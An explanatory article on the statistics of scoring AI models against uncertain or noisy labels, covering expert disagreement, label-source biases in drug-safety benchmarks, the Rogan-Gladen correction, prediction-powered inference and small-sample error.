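When experts disagree, the evaluator may have no better source to check the label against. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the split in the experts' votes to calculate how well an expert would score. If three of five doctors say that an X-ray shows a disease, the majority label is yes, and another doctor with similar training has about a 60% chance of saying yes and being marked correct. An expert's expected accuracy, *p*, is the average share of votes for the majority answer across the questions. On 100 questions with a 60% majority on each, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more.

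The F1 score falls further when positive cases are rare, because it combines sensitivity with precision, the share of yes answers that match a positive label. If *m* is the share of questions with a positive label, then

precision = *mp* / (*mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*))

F1 = 2*mp* / (2*mp* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a positive label and the other 990 have a negative one, and an expert matches 90% of the labels in each group. The expert answers yes for 9 of the 10 positives and 99 of the 990 negatives. Only 9 of the 108 yes answers match a positive label, so precision is 8% and F1 is 0.15, although accuracy is 90%.

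| Share of positive labels | F1 if *p* is 90% | F1 if *p* is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.03 |

These figures assume that experts disagree as often about negative cases as about positive ones. Experts can probably rule out a rare disease easily in most people who don't have it, so the bottom row may be too pessimistic.

Elangovan and colleagues tested the formulas on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. They compared the majority labels with the answers of three other radiologists and several models, including GPT-5.1 and a preview of Gemini 3, both now out of date. The table gives the accuracy for two of the nine findings.

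| Finding | Radiologists who agreed on the label | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, such as tubes | 3 of 5 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |
| Lung opacity | 3 of 5 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| | 4 of 5 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 79% |
| | 5 of 5 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |

Across all nine findings, the other radiologists averaged 95% when the label was unanimous and 63% when the vote was three to two, close to what the accuracy formula predicts. The models were 26 points behind the radiologists at spotting medical devices on the unanimous X-rays, but only 5 to 7 points behind on the most disputed ones. An evaluator who used only disputed X-rays could conclude that the models were nearly as good as radiologists.

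This analysis assumes that the majority label is correct. That is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know what most radiologists would report. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the patient has the disease, all five radiologists can be wrong, and the formulas don't account for that. A disputed label also remains uncertain after adjudication, because another adjudicator might have decided differently.

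A model can score higher than the level of agreement among the experts who set the labels. If every vote were three to two, a typical expert would score 60%, but a model that could predict which answer the panel would favour would score 100%. Elangovan and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that any classifier's expected accuracy equals the level of agreement.

### Which answers each source favours

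Each source of labels tends to err in a particular direction, so it also tends to favour particular answers.

| Source of the label | Usual error | Answer it wrongly rewards | Answer it wrongly marks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of reported cases | Makes widely used drugs look too dangerous and new or little-used drugs too safe | A strong warning about a well-known drug, or reassurance about a new one | A correct warning about a drug with few users |
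| Single case reports | Treats an unusual choice as the only right one | An inventive treatment | A sensible conventional treatment |
| Published studies of benefit | Overstates how well treatments work | Enthusiasm | Justified doubt |
| Published trials, on harms | Leaves out side effects | Reassurance | A correct warning |
| Negative controls | Labels an undiscovered harm "no harm" | Reassurance | A correct warning |
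| Expert panels | Repeats what the members all learned | The conventional opinion | A correct minority view |

These are tendencies, and individual labels can err the other way. Combining two sources does not necessarily cancel their errors. Suppose a benchmark labels drugs harmful based on case counts and harmless when a literature search finds no evidence of harm. Both labels depend on how much doctors have written about a drug. A model could score well by answering "harmful" for drugs with many articles and "harmless" for the rest, even if it had no information about their actual risks.

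### Reporting more than one score

Reporting results separately for certain and disputed labels keeps the disputed ones from hiding differences between models, but the certain group can be too small to support firm conclusions. Gemini 3's F1 for spotting an enlarged heart was 0.66 across all the X-rays, close to the radiologists' 0.68. On the unanimous X-rays, its F1 was 0.35 and theirs was 0.70, but only 6 of those 162 X-rays had a positive label. Drugs whose labels are certain are also mostly old and well studied. Separating the labels also cannot reveal errors that all the raters share.

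The evaluator should also report false reassurance and false alarms separately. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs are harmful and a model classifies every drug correctly. If 20 reference labels are wrong, the model's measured accuracy is 98% whichever drugs are mislabelled, but its apparent error rates depend on the direction of the mistakes. If 20 harmful drugs are mislabelled as harmless, the model appears to give false alarms about 20 of the 920 drugs labelled harmless, or 2%. If 20 harmless drugs are mislabelled as harmful, it appears to give false reassurance about 20 of the 120 drugs labelled harmful, or 17%.

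Reporting the rates separately lets the evaluator apply the table of directions. If the negative controls are doubtful, the evaluator should recheck the false alarms before attributing them to the model. But separating the rates does not correct them, and both will be wrong if the list contains both kinds of error.

Another check is sensitivity analysis, which here means scoring the same answers under several defensible labelling rules. Suppose a test has 70 drugs with settled labels and 30 disputed drugs with one to eleven published cases each. Model A gets 63 of the settled drugs right and calls 25 of the disputed ones harmful. Model B gets 59 of the settled drugs right and calls 5 disputed ones harmful.

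| Rule for the 30 disputed drugs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as harmful | 88% | 64% |
| Count them as harmless | 68% | 84% |
| Leave them out | 90% | 84% |

Model A did slightly better on the settled drugs, but which model scores higher overall depends on the labeling rule. An evaluator who published only one row would make a result that depends on that rule look like a difference between the models.

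Model rankings sometimes change less than this when labels are corrected. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines image benchmarks whose compilers had kept pictures that models got wrong. Accepting an additional plausible label raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points on a sample of 598 images. On one of the benchmarks, however, the original and corrected rankings were very similar, with a Kendall's τ of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in ten popular test sets, but correcting them left the rankings unchanged.

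These results are reassuring for picture labels, but less so for labels about drugs, where models may have learned from the same incomplete literature that produced the labels. Trying several scoring rules also cannot reveal an error that every rule retains. For example, a rule that accepts extra labels still gives credit for matching an original label that is wrong.

### Correcting a score with the Rogan-Gladen formula

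If experts can check a sample, the evaluator can estimate how often the cheap labels are wrong and correct the score. In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges. If *q*₁ is the chance that the judge accepts a right answer and *q*₀ is the chance that it rejects a wrong one, the corrected accuracy is

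*a* = (*s* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In their main example, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. It would accept 60% of the answers from a model whose true accuracy is 50%, and 84% of those from a model whose true accuracy is 90%. The formula recovers both true figures, since (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 and (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.90. Without the correction, the score is too high for models whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for models above it.

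Correcting the score adds uncertainty. Suppose this judge accepts 70% of a model's answers, which implies a true accuracy of about 67%. Checking 100 right and 100 wrong answers leaves a margin of error of about 8 points either way by Lee and colleagues' large-sample formula, even if the judge has graded an unlimited number of answers. Reducing the margin to 5 points requires checking about 540 answers.

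Correcting a model's score using very few checked labels can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the specificity for one catalogue from only three checked labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Some researchers set such results to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, but a negative rate is also a sign that the estimated error rates may be wrong.

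A more serious problem is that one set of error rates may not fit every model. Suppose an evaluator knows that 20% of the yes-or-no labels are wrong and sets both *q*₁ and *q*₀ to 0.8. A model with a true accuracy of 70% repeats three-quarters of the label errors and therefore scores 80%. The formula gives (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 100%, which is further from the truth than the raw score. For this model, 93% of right answers match the labels, but only 50% of wrong answers conflict with them. With those rates, the formula gives the correct 70%, but the evaluator can learn them only by checking this model's answers.

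Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions that had an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
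| Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate checks | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the error rates made a wrong result much worse. Using separate rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. For Gemma's answers, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 was only 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. Only the last method put the correct model ahead, and even its interval excluded the true size of the lead.

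### Joining a few checked labels to many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference measures the cheap labels' average error directly, without estimating the two error rates. Suppose a model answers 2,000 questions and a cheap grader accepts 80% of the answers. Experts then check a random 100 of them. The grader had accepted 82 of these, but the experts accept only 76, so the grader's acceptance rate was 6 points too high in the sample. The corrected score is 80% − 6 points = 74%.

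The corrected score can be more precise than the experts' 100 verdicts alone. If the grader and the experts disagreed on 10 of the 100 answers, the corrected score has a standard error of about 3.2 points, compared with 4.3 points for the verdicts alone. The experts would have to check about 175 answers to reach 3.2 points without the grader. But if the grader and the experts had disagreed on 30 answers, with the same net difference of 6, the standard error would be 5.5 points, so using the grader's labels would have made the estimate less precise.

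A tuned version called PPI++, which Fiedler used, gives the cheap labels less weight when they are less informative. The evaluator must estimate this weight from the checked sample, which adds error. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for normally distributed data, the tuned version beats the checked labels alone only if the correlation between cheap and checked labels is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of checks. This threshold is 0.14 for 50 checks and 0.35 for 10. Yes-or-no labels are not normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

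Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula in large samples. But prediction-powered inference needs the checked answers to be representative. If experts check mostly easy questions, the average error in their sample will not apply to the rest. The Rogan-Gladen formula still works when the share of right answers differs between the checked sample and the rest, but only if the grader's two error rates are the same in both. Evaluators should choose the checks at random and use prediction-powered inference when possible. If they can't sample at random, they need a reason to believe the error rates are stable before using the Rogan-Gladen formula.

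Both methods also assume that the checked labels are correct. Chew and Williams (2026) simulated the effect of wrong labels in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. They used labels from two fallible human coders to correct a classifier's estimate of how common something was. The resulting 95% intervals should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but did so only 82% of the time in the easiest scenario and 43% in the hardest.

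Chew and Williams' solution is to have an adjudicator settle a random part of the checked sample, then use those decisions to correct for the coders' errors. In simulations, this brought the intervals' coverage back to about 95%. However, the simulated adjudicator was always right, and they acknowledge that a biased adjudicator would bias the result.

### When nobody can supply trusted labels

Where evidence is sparse, the evaluator may have no correct labels to use for the correction. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) points out that prediction-powered methods assume an expert can assign the true label, an assumption that fails when the text lacks the necessary information. A specialist can check whether three case reports describe what a compiler claims and whether the label follows the compiler's rule, but still doesn't know how often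 the drug injures people. The corrected score then measures how well the model's answers agree with the rule rather than how accurate they are about the drug.

Well-studied drugs make a poor trusted sample because their labels are probably more accurate than the others. Suppose 2% of labels are wrong for well-studied drugs and 20% for rarely used ones, and a model scores 74% on the rarely used drugs. If the model's errors are independent of the labels' errors, its true accuracy on those drugs is 90%, but correcting the score with the 2% rate gives only 75%.

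Adding more untrusted graders does not solve the problem without further assumptions. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves that if models' errors can depend on one another in any way, and no outside evidence limits those errors, the models' verdicts leave the true rate completely undetermined. Asking one model repeatedly also helps little. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model carried about as much information as one or two independent ratings.

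*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) replaces trusted labels with an assumption about errors. The method needs at least three imperfect labels per item, and their errors must be independent once the analyst accounts for the true answer and the item's observed features. This is more realistic than the Dawid-Skene algorithm's assumption that errors are independent given the true answer alone, because several models may struggle with the same long or complicated texts. But if three models learned the same false claim from the same case report, their errors may still be correlated after the analyst accounts for the question's wording.

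Contradictions can expose some shared errors without labels. An evaluator can ask two models whether a drug raises the risk of liver injury and, separately, whether it does not. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share at least one error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses such checks to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. In one example, the check finds six shared errors but misses four others, in which the models were consistently wrong. Finding no shared errors this way therefore does not show that the models are independent.

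The evaluator can also report the range of true accuracies consistent with the score. Rearranging the formula for shared errors gives *a* = *s* + *e* − 2*o*. If a model scores 80% and 10% of the labels are wrong, its true accuracy is between 70% and 90%. If 20% are wrong, it is between 60% and 100%. Even this range requires an estimate of how many labels are wrong, but readers can substitute their own.

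### What 50 checked questions can settle

Suppose the evaluator obtains trustworthy labels for 50 randomly chosen questions, and the model answers 45 of them correctly. The standard error is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 50, or about 4.2 percentage points. A 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from about 79% to 96%, so the model could be mediocre or excellent.

| Checked questions | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
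|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points |
| 900 | 1.0 point |

The sample is even less informative about false reassurance. If 10 of the 50 drugs are harmful and the model identifies all 10, it could still miss up to 26% of harmful drugs in general, by the same 95% standard that evaluators use for "no harm" labels.

Giving two models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but 50 questions may still be too few. Suppose both models are right or both are wrong on 44 questions, and of the other six, model A gets five right and model B gets one. Model A leads by 8 percentage points, but two equally good models would split six questions at least this unevenly about 22% of the time.

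Evaluators can make better use of their checks by choosing more questions on which the cheap labels disagree. They have to record how likely each question was to be chosen and give more weight to the less likely ones. They must also check some questions on which the labels agree, as Chew and Williams advise.
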